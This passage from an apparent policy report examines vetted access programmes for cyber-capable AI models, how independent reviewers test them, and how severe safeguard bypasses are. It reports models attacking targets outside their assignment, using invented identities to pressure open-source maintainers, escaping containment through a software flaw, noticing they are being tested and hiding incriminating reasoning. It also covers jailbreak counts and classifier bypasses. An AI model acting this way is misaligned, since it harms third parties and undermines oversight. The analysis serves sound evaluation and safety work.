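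On 6 October Anthropic combined the two programmes and kept the second one's name. The new version has three tiers, which all include the Mythos models but differ in how much the classifiers block. Without applying, anyone can still use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | None by default |
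| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | 25 |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at each step. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, based on an identity check, a description of the applicant's security work and a statement that certain controls are in place. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and, at least every seven days, replace the keys that connect their programs to the model. From 15 December, the sign-in must resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.

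Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm can prove its standing with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Without either, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and a recent example of its work. Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant for Specialized Access, but it moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

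Every tier still blocks some requests based on their content. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. This makes sense because a user's identity matters less when an activity has almost no defensive use.

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multistage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. With the ordinary public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and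 the model completed 34.

The same model received the same tasks here, and only the user's level of access changed the result. Removing the capability cannot distinguish between users in this way. The test also shows how much the restriction depends on controlling admission to the middle tier, Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without any safeguards as 67.6%, nearly the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. On these tasks, the safeguards would not hinder someone who obtained a Red Team account by fraud. The four successes under Defense Access are a smaller concern, but that tier is the easiest to enter and has no default limit on users.

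Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can share advanced cyber skills safely. The results show that the classifiers mostly follow the tiers, but not whether the right people end up in each tier.

### Monitoring and customers' data

Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. This partly makes up for the weak check on authority, because a reviewer may notice a tester moving from one company's systems to another's.

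But the same records could describe unrepaired flaws in a bank or a hospital, which would be useful to anyone who broke into Anthropic's systems. The company plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Organisations already exempt from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with no retention. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers more than most, but it is less likely to notice if an attacker takes over one of their accounts.

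### Who cannot get Anthropic's access

Defense Access is much broader than Glasswing. In July, Moussouris expected that most organisations in the greatest need of help would never qualify for Mythos 5. The programme now includes later Mythos models and is open to small firms, open-source maintainers and individuals on paid plans, so she seems to have been too pessimistic about eligibility. It is unclear whether many small organisations will apply and put the controls in place.

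Red Team Access is open to organisations but not individuals. A freelance penetration tester can use Defense Access to look for flaws independently and report them, but would need Red Team Access for the most relevant work, which is attacking a client's systems with permission. A testing firm that qualifies still needs separate approval before it uses the model for customers.

Some applicants may fail to qualify for reasons other than their competence. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the applicant to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but an honest security team can do little about its country's laws.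 Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Sharing results without sharing the model

Defenders who don't qualify may still benefit from the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack. Since 21 August, companies on Claude's Enterprise plans have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but can't give Mythos 5 their own instructions.

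For the invoice program, the company would learn of the missing check and receive a patch, but no one could ask for a working exploit. A security firm can offer something similar as a managed service. Its own staff use the model, and the customer receives only the finished report or repaired code.

This suits code repair well, since the customer needs the result more than the conversation. It is less useful for penetration testing, where the tester has to react to what each step reveals. The output can also still do harm, because a patch points to the flaw it repairs. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository.

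### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, both open to approved individuals and organisations that do authorised work. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, including those who search for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or check patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced vulnerability research, exploit development and attack simulations. OpenAI's stated rules are more generous to lone researchers than Anthropic's because they allow approved individuals to use Red.

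The two companies also give users access to the capability in different ways. Anthropic gives every tier the same models and adjusts the classifiers around them. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around OpenAI's general models, but the models still refuse some requests because OpenAI trained them to. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI therefore trains separate models that refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had encountered high refusal rates across the leading models.

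OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login, shows how much difference the separate training makes.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a program that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the code. A penetration tester might use such a program to show what an intruder could steal, but an intruder might use it too.

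For these requests, Blue members got almost no more help than the public. Blue may help much more with incident response or code review, which the test did not cover. The figures also measure only whether a model responds, not how good the response is. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which the company attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. Much of what Red added in August was readiness to help, while the gain in skill was more mixed.

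OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal statements that members sign. Since 1 September it has required individual members to sign in with a physical security key. It also encourages customers who use its coding agent to switch on automatic review of risky actions, which can block destructive steps. Members can opt out of letting OpenAI train its models on their Daybreak use, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. Opting out does not switch off the monitoring.

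OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Its August announcement lists no excluded countries, but some researchers outside the United States and Europe have reported losing Blue access. If access depends on users' identity and work, a pattern of losses by location needs an explanation.

OpenAI also used Daybreak to stage the general release of GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first, in September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ordinary customers would get it within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

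### Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model, on 30 September and initially restricted access to it. The company had previously emphasised a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code repeatedly. It now also gives vetted defenders access to Argon without cyber safeguards through its Fairwind Program (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Fortune).

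Shao does not describe how Google vets applicants, what it monitors, how long it keeps their data or whom it turns away. Removing the safeguards altogether makes those decisions more important, because no classifier is left to block misuse if Google admits the wrong user.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has gone furthest in adding these capabilities instead of removing them. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training in finding vulnerabilities, testing how attackers could exploit them and helping to write fixes. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, and the model left that scope in fewer than 1% of runs in OpenAI's own test.

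Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI increased this capability rather than trying to remove it, and gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests how well models turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The Russian outlet The Insider reports a score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

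Astra, a general model, had already gained 10.3 of the 16.4 points between the two Cyber models, and the special training added about 6. Some of those 6 may come from fewer refusals, although OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. A developer who wanted to keep dangerous skill out of general models by confining it to a special edition would therefore also have to hold back much of what Astra learned in ordinary training.

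OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine could use these exploits to take complete control of it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that independent verification is limited. A senior Mozilla engineer gave the Firefox result some outside support, saying the model had uncovered unknown severe flaws and helped ship fixes.

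OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. In a thief's hands, the Linux exploits would threaten any machine without the patches.

OpenAI therefore released the model first to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to include all Red customers within weeks. Early users included Mozilla, Cisco and the security company Palo Alto Networks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, so a stolen key alone should not be enough to use the model. OpenAI also monitors whether the model's actions match the user's authorisation and limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. To reach defenders who can't afford such tools, it is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and providers of essential services.

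### Restricting access by nationality

These schemes approve people based on their work and organisations based on their standing. An order like the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sorts users by citizenship, which has little to do with either. For example, a US bank with Red Team Access might have eight testers, including one Indian citizen and one German citizen. Even if Anthropic had verified the bank and the bank had attested to background checks, those two testers would lose access under the order, while a US colleague who was careless with passwords would keep it.

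Foreign organisations would drop out unless they obtained a licence. Samsung and SK Hynix are Glasswing members because so many others, including people in the United States, rely on their products. An order that stopped them from using the model to find flaws would leave those flaws in American devices too.

The June directive also covered the developer's own staff, who come from many countries. A laboratory that had to shut out its foreign employees could lose people who train its classifiers and investigate misuse, and vetted access depends on that work.

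Anthropic would still find such an order hard to apply. The verification programme accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, but a licence generally does not establish citizenship. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, an administrator can add colleagues without a new application. To comply without cutting everyone off again, Anthropic would need evidence of nationality for every user.

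A government might still defend a nationality rule because other states can press their citizens to hand over access, and US prosecutors have less power over people abroad. But both risks depend heavily on where someone lives and works, so the rule is a poor fit for a foreign engineer in California. Anthropic's terms already let it weigh the risks of diversion and compelled access for each organisation. A nationality check also would not stop a foreign intelligence service that had stolen an American tester's credentials.

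## What independent review of a restricted model requires

When a developer limits a model to approved users, it also limits who can check claims about it. In June 2026 the public heard from Anthropic, which had run its own comparisons, from officials who described no tests in detail, and from one outsider who had read Amazon's report. They were judging different evidence, so their statements could not confirm or refute one another.

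### Four kinds of review

"Independent review" can mean at least four activities, and each needs different access.

| Kind of review | Question | Access the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a report | Does the evidence support the conclusions? | The full report, with the prompts, outputs and logs behind it |
| Capability testing | What can the model do with its safeguards off? | The unprotected model and a safe place to run it |
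| Safeguard testing | Can users get past the protections? | The product as customers get it, many attempts, and a record of what the classifiers blocked |
| Behavioural testing | Does the model stay within its instructions when it could overstep them? | The model working as an agent, realistic tasks, and its written reasoning |

A good result in one kind of review is weak evidence of a good result in the others. Fable 5 could have excellent safeguards and still be as skilled at attacks as Mythos 5. A model could also refuse every criminal's request but attack the wrong company's computers while working for an honest tester.

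### Moussouris's reading of the Amazon report

Anthropic sent Moussouris the report privately and asked for her opinion, apparently before anyone expected export controls. She was well qualified. According to Luta Security, she co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes to pay outsiders for finding flaws. She also spent years in the US expert group that renegotiated international export controls on "intrusion software". Their 2013 wording had accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

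Someone with this background can tell from a report whether the requests resemble ordinary defensive work and whether a script is a test or an attack. But the report alone won't show them whether the technique would have worked on harder flaws, or whether the researchers left out failed attempts. Moussouris describes what the report contains and mentions no tests of her own. Her boldest claim is that nobody can remove the behaviour without weakening the model for defence. That is a prediction about retraining, and she can't test it by reading a report about prompts.

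She also took a side in the dispute by joining others in the security industry in signing an open letter that asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. She says the other signers had not read the report. She also serves on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees, so she had ties to both the department and Anthropic. Her reading may still be right, but outsiders cannot check it because they cannot see the report.

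### The Zero Energy test

Reviewers need more than a report to test a model's capabilities. In December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented results from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the test.

UK AISI spent five months preparing the range with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers deliberately did not plant a route to the target, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC found no complete way in.

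Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. It received no hints and had to recover a secret that would give it administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports the typical times and costs, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports the number of runs.

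| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had not expected any public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026. AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, and better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve on it.

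Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A router error let the models reach internal servers directly, when they should have had to break into other machines first. UK AISI's own review had missed the error, and the next version will correct it. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with their virtual machines. No security team was watching the network, which was small and had no cloud services.

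Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

The test also does not measure the baseline *A₀*, the best that attackers can do with freely available tools, because all three models belong to OpenAI and none is open-weight. UK AISI plans to test other companies' models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach a similar level in 2027. Until someone tests an open-weight model on Zero Energy, the results show what an unprotected Astra model can do, but not how much it adds to what attackers already have.

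### CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic said in its 30 June announcement that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement did not include the number of attempts, the attack methods or the success rate.

CAISI's favourable verdict on the old safeguards is puzzling, because Amazon had bypassed them and CAISI belongs to the department that then restricted the model. CAISI may have considered the bypass minor, or may have judged how well the safeguards resisted attacks in general. The department may also have acted mainly on its fears about foreign military intelligence. It would help to know when CAISI ran its tests, because a favourable result before 12 June would mean the department already had evidence against its decision.

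A more useful verdict would relate success to effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such measure, in which an attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if all of them fail. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. The risk may be much lower than a calculation that treats each attempt as independent would suggest, because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason and Anthropic can ban the attacker's account.

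The reviewer should also use attacks that the developer has not trained against. OpenAI tested Astra with fixed prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training. It ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the results measure only the model's own resistance. To judge Fable 5, CAISI would have needed the complete system, including the fallback to Opus 4.8.

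Finally, a safeguard test has to count the harmless requests that the system blocks, because a classifier that rejected every request would be impossible to bypass but useless to defenders.

### Simulated attacks outside the assigned target

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment. It gave Astra difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated responses from the internet and the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system.

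When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). For instance, it tried to get malicious code into a simulated open-source project and created false identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

The wording of the instructions made a large difference, which suggests that Astra often treated anything not forbidden as allowed. A human tester would not need to be told that strangers' software is off limits. Even the lower rate would mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 comparable runs, which could matter in wide use.

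UK AISI also read Astra's written reasoning in a group of runs that were more likely to end in a violation. Astra considered the limits of its assignment in all of them. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

The main uncertainty is whether Astra believed the targets were real. It often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew nobody could be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. But UK AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond what they were allowed to do. A model's belief that its target is fake therefore offers little protection if that belief can be wrong.

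OpenAI's own test gave a more favourable result. OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Astra's rate of overstepping was therefore 0%, 0.4% or 12%, depending on the test, so a single percentage means little without the tasks and instructions that produced it.

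### How to check OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Cyber

The same problem affects GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that the model left its authorised scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

To check OpenAI's published rate of scope violations, a reviewer would first need to know what OpenAI counted as a violation. Scanning a neighbouring machine is less serious than breaking into it, and counting only break-ins would give a lower rate. The reviewer would also need the instructions given to the model, since Astra's results changed thirtyfold when UK AISI altered its instructions. The reviewer should also be able to read a random sample of the runs that OpenAI marked as clean. If OpenAI's graders missed half the violations, the true rate would be twice the published one.

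Rerunning the test would be expensive because violations are rare. At a true rate of 0.07%, there is a 70% chance that 500 runs would contain no violation. A reviewer who found none in 500 runs could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%. To show that it is no higher than 0.07%, the reviewer would need about 4,300 runs without a violation. At Zero Energy's median cost of $168 per run, they would cost more than $700,000.

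Confirming that GPT-6 Cyber oversteps less often than its predecessor would take much less testing. At the published rates, the older model would commit about 28 violations in 500 runs and the newer one probably none. A sensible reviewer would run a test of about that size on new tasks and spend the rest of the budget reading OpenAI's records.

The reviewer would also have to find out whether the model detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days and could see the reasoning on only two of them. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

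One way to reduce this problem is to exclude tasks on which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on its employees' past coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. It received about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being tested. A reviewer could ask for the same calculation for GPT-6 Cyber.

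This check relies on the model writing down its suspicions. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The reviewer should therefore also test how realistic the simulation is. OpenAI did this by asking another model to tell real records from simulated ones. That model mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

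Records of customers' work with GPT-6 Cyber would be better still, because the targets are real. To protect its customers, OpenAI would probably have to remove identifying details or let the reviewer read the records at OpenAI's premises.

The outside test by the security company Irregular measured Astra's skill at attack, so it does not settle the question. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 100% of the individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their success rates at avoiding detection were nearly the same, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol.

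Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while UK AISI reported that the same model took over a hardened network every time. The two organizations may have meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy also had a router error and one password protection disabled, either of which could explain part of the difference.

### Five tests of independence

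A reviewer can be more independent in some respects than in others. To compare reviewers, it helps to ask who chose them, who pays them, what they may see, whether others can repeat their work, and who controls what becomes public.

| Reviewer | Chosen by | Paid by | Saw | Repeatable by others | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moussouris | Anthropic | She mentions no payment | Amazon's report | No, because the report is unpublished | She published her own opinion |
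| Amazon | Itself, possibly at the government's request | Itself | Fable 5, Mythos and Opus | Anthropic repeated part of it | Amazon declined to discuss it |
| CAISI | US government | US government | Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Not from the details Anthropic gave | Anthropic announced the verdict |
| UK AISI | UK government, with the developer's consent | UK government | Models with safeguards off, some before release | Only with access to the range and the unprotected models | UK AISI published Zero Energy, and OpenAI published the scope results |
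| Irregular | Irregular and OpenAI, apparently | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Only with Irregular's challenges | Irregular published its own assessment |

Moussouris's review is weakest in how she was selected, since Anthropic could have picked someone whose views it already knew. She could publish freely, but she had seen less than any other reviewer.

Amazon had hands-on access and no need to please Anthropic. But its interests were mixed, because it has invested in Anthropic and also has its own frontier models. Its silence did the most damage to the debate, because outsiders could not compare its findings with the descriptions Anthropic and the officials gave.

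CAISI is independent of Anthropic but not of the Commerce Department, which had a decision to defend. A favourable verdict on the safeguards is more believable because it did not help the department's case. CAISI's independence from developers could also weaken, because Anthropic has promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. Testers may need the computing power, but they should be able to refuse it and still do their work.

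UK AISI does best overall, although it needs developers' consent to test a model before release or with safeguards off. It publishes results that embarrass developers and has published its own mistakes. It had less control over the simulations of out-of-scope attacks, which OpenAI summarised in its system card. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting these findings. OpenAI did disclose them, but people who read only the announcement would have got a more flattering picture of the model.

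Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that finding new flaws in live software makes a poor benchmark, because success depends on timing and luck, and nobody can fairly reuse a flaw once it is public. The company therefore brings real systems into a controlled environment. Other testers could repeat that work only if Irregular shared its challenges privately, because publishing them would spoil them as tests of later models.

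### Breaches during evaluations

Testing a model's attack skills with its safeguards off can lead to a real attack. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 trials of seven models that the institute ran on two cyber ranges in July 2026. In 10 trials, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

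The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out to reach it. In some trials, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

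A model under test can sometimes reach outside systems even without direct internet access. In the evaluation that led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI had given its models no direct access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. Testers therefore have to assume that the software around the model has flaws, and keep both on machines with no route to outside systems.

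Monitoring has to catch unauthorised actions while the test is running. In UK AISI's tests, such actions began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July, after unusual data left a test machine. Staff stopped every trial within an hour. A monitor designed for the evaluation could have blocked the first action. Testers should also confirm that each task has a legitimate solution and state the limits explicitly. The simulations with Astra suggest that clear limits prevent most violations, but containment should not depend on the model obeying them.

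UK AISI made several of these changes. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that UK AISI separately monitored the models to keep them within the test. Removing internet access makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker can look things up and download tools.

After a breach, the people affected need to know first. UK AISI told GitHub, where most of the events took place, before it published anything, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users. OpenAI reported the flaw its models had used to the software's maker. A full account is safe to publish only after these steps, and it should give the number of trials and the causes so that other testers can check their own systems. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour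 and intends to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

Ordinary security testing offers a model for preventing such incidents. In a new NCSC scheme for simulated attacks on critical infrastructure, approved testers first agree with the client on effects they must avoid. According to ITPro's *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*, they also register each exercise with the NCSC beforehand, and the client can stop it at any time. Testers of AI models could do the same, and either the developer or a public body could halt a run.

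### Promised and actual access

When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers, and that it would share new safeguards for the government to test independently. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5.

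These promises would let the government test both the model's capabilities and its safeguards, but they do not commit either side to publishing the results. Anthropic's staff could save testers days of work by explaining the system, though they should have no part in the verdict.

Outside reviewers have had only short periods to test models. Apollo had three days with Astra. According to Diario TI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and UK AISI published its results on 1 December. The test was therefore early enough to inform OpenAI's release decision, but customers got the model before they could read the findings. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so three or four days leaves reviewers little time to find a faulty set-up and start again.

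The executive order of 2 June makes its 30 days of government access voluntary. Anthropic has called for binding rules that apply to all frontier developers. Without such rules, a developer can shorten the next reviewer's access after an unwelcome report.

### A review for the June dispute

The dispute over Fable 5 depended largely on facts that a competent team could have established in about ten days. The team would have had to determine whether Amazon's technique gave users more help with attacks than they could get elsewhere, whether it worked only for repairing code or also for other tasks that the safeguards should block, and how much defensive work blocking the technique would obstruct.

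Anthropic's own comparison does not fully answer the first question, since other models may have found the known and planted flaws in Amazon's report only because those flaws were easy to find. The review would need to test models on flaws that weaker models miss.

The task set could have four parts:

- the examples from Amazon's report, to confirm that the technique works as described
- 100 unpublished flaws that Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 usually cannot
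- 50 requests to build attacks, to see whether the technique reaches beyond repair
- 200 ordinary requests to fix and test code, to measure the cost of a block

The team would give the hard flaws to Fable 5 twice, once with a direct request for a security review and once with Amazon's wording. It would also give them to Mythos 5, to show the most the shared model can do, and to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Each model would get the same number of attempts and the same budget.

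Suppose Mythos 5 found 80 of the 100 hard flaws and the best of the other models found 10. If Fable 5 with Amazon's wording found 12, the difference could easily be chance, and Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no unique capability would hold up. If Fable 5 found 70, the officials would have had good reason to worry, even though the flaws in Amazon's report were minor. The team would have to record which model produced each answer, since a fallback to Opus 4.8 could make Fable 5 look weaker than it is.

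CAISI and UK AISI could run the tests together, with three or four working defenders chosen at random from a list agreed before any dispute. Public money would pay for the work. Amazon's researchers would demonstrate the technique, and Moussouris could explain her reading of the report, but neither would vote on the findings. Lutnick would have had to grant a licence first, because his directive would have covered UK AISI's staff.

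The team would reproduce Amazon's results in the first two days and run the comparison tests over the next five. Anthropic, Amazon and the Commerce Department would then have two days to point out errors, and the team would publish its summary on the tenth day. The actual controls lasted 18 days. During the review, Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and left the model available for other work, while Glasswing partners kept Mythos 5. If the early results had shown that the technique produced dangerous attacks, the government could still have asked for a full withdrawal.

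The public summary would give the number of tasks and attempts, the success rate of each model, the share of ordinary repair requests blocked before and after any change, and any disagreement among the reviewers. It would leave out the exact prompts, the unrepaired flaws and any attack code. The team would keep those for other approved testers, who could then repeat the work.

Such a review would not test Moussouris's claim about removal, because that requires comparing the model before and after retraining, which could take months. It also would not show whether foreign military intelligence was likely to obtain the models, because that depends on evidence the government may have to keep secret.

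## How to judge the severity of a reported bypass

A ten-day review could have measured how well Amazon's technique worked, but someone would still have had to decide whether the result was serious. In June both sides accepted that the technique got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about whether that mattered and had no common measure to settle it. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that developers had no agreed standard for choosing which bypasses to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

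### Broken promises and attackers' gains

The two sides in effect used different standards. Under what could be called the promise standard, a bypass is serious if the safeguard failed to do what the developer said it would. Under the gain standard, a bypass is serious only if it gives attackers something they could not get from other tools.

The promise standard is close to the usual definition of a jailbreak. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft, which describes a jailbreak as a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail. Testers who apply this standard count failures. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, which pays researchers for bypasses, found that 11 known techniques worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The drop suggests that the safeguards had improved, but 11 is a minimum because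 the suspension of Fable 5 cut the tests short. The counts do not measure what an attacker could have done with the answers.

One advantage of the promise standard is that testers can see directly whether the model answered a request that should have been blocked. To measure gain, they also have to know what attackers can already do, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of that baseline an open question. A failure is also a warning about requests nobody has tried. Only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's attack capabilities, so an official who learned that a reworded request had got past those safeguards had reason to worry before anyone knew what else would.

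The argument for the gain standard is that safeguards exist to prevent harm, and a bypass adds no harm if attackers can get the same help from a free tool. Counting failures also penalises cautious developers. Suppose one developer blocks only requests for exploits, while another also blocks ordinary code review to be safe. A user who tricks the second developer's model into reviewing code has found a bypass, but could have got the same review from the first developer's model by asking. Anthropic puts the known bypasses of Fable 5 in this class and calls them "minor", meaning that they unlock only what was blocked as a safety margin.

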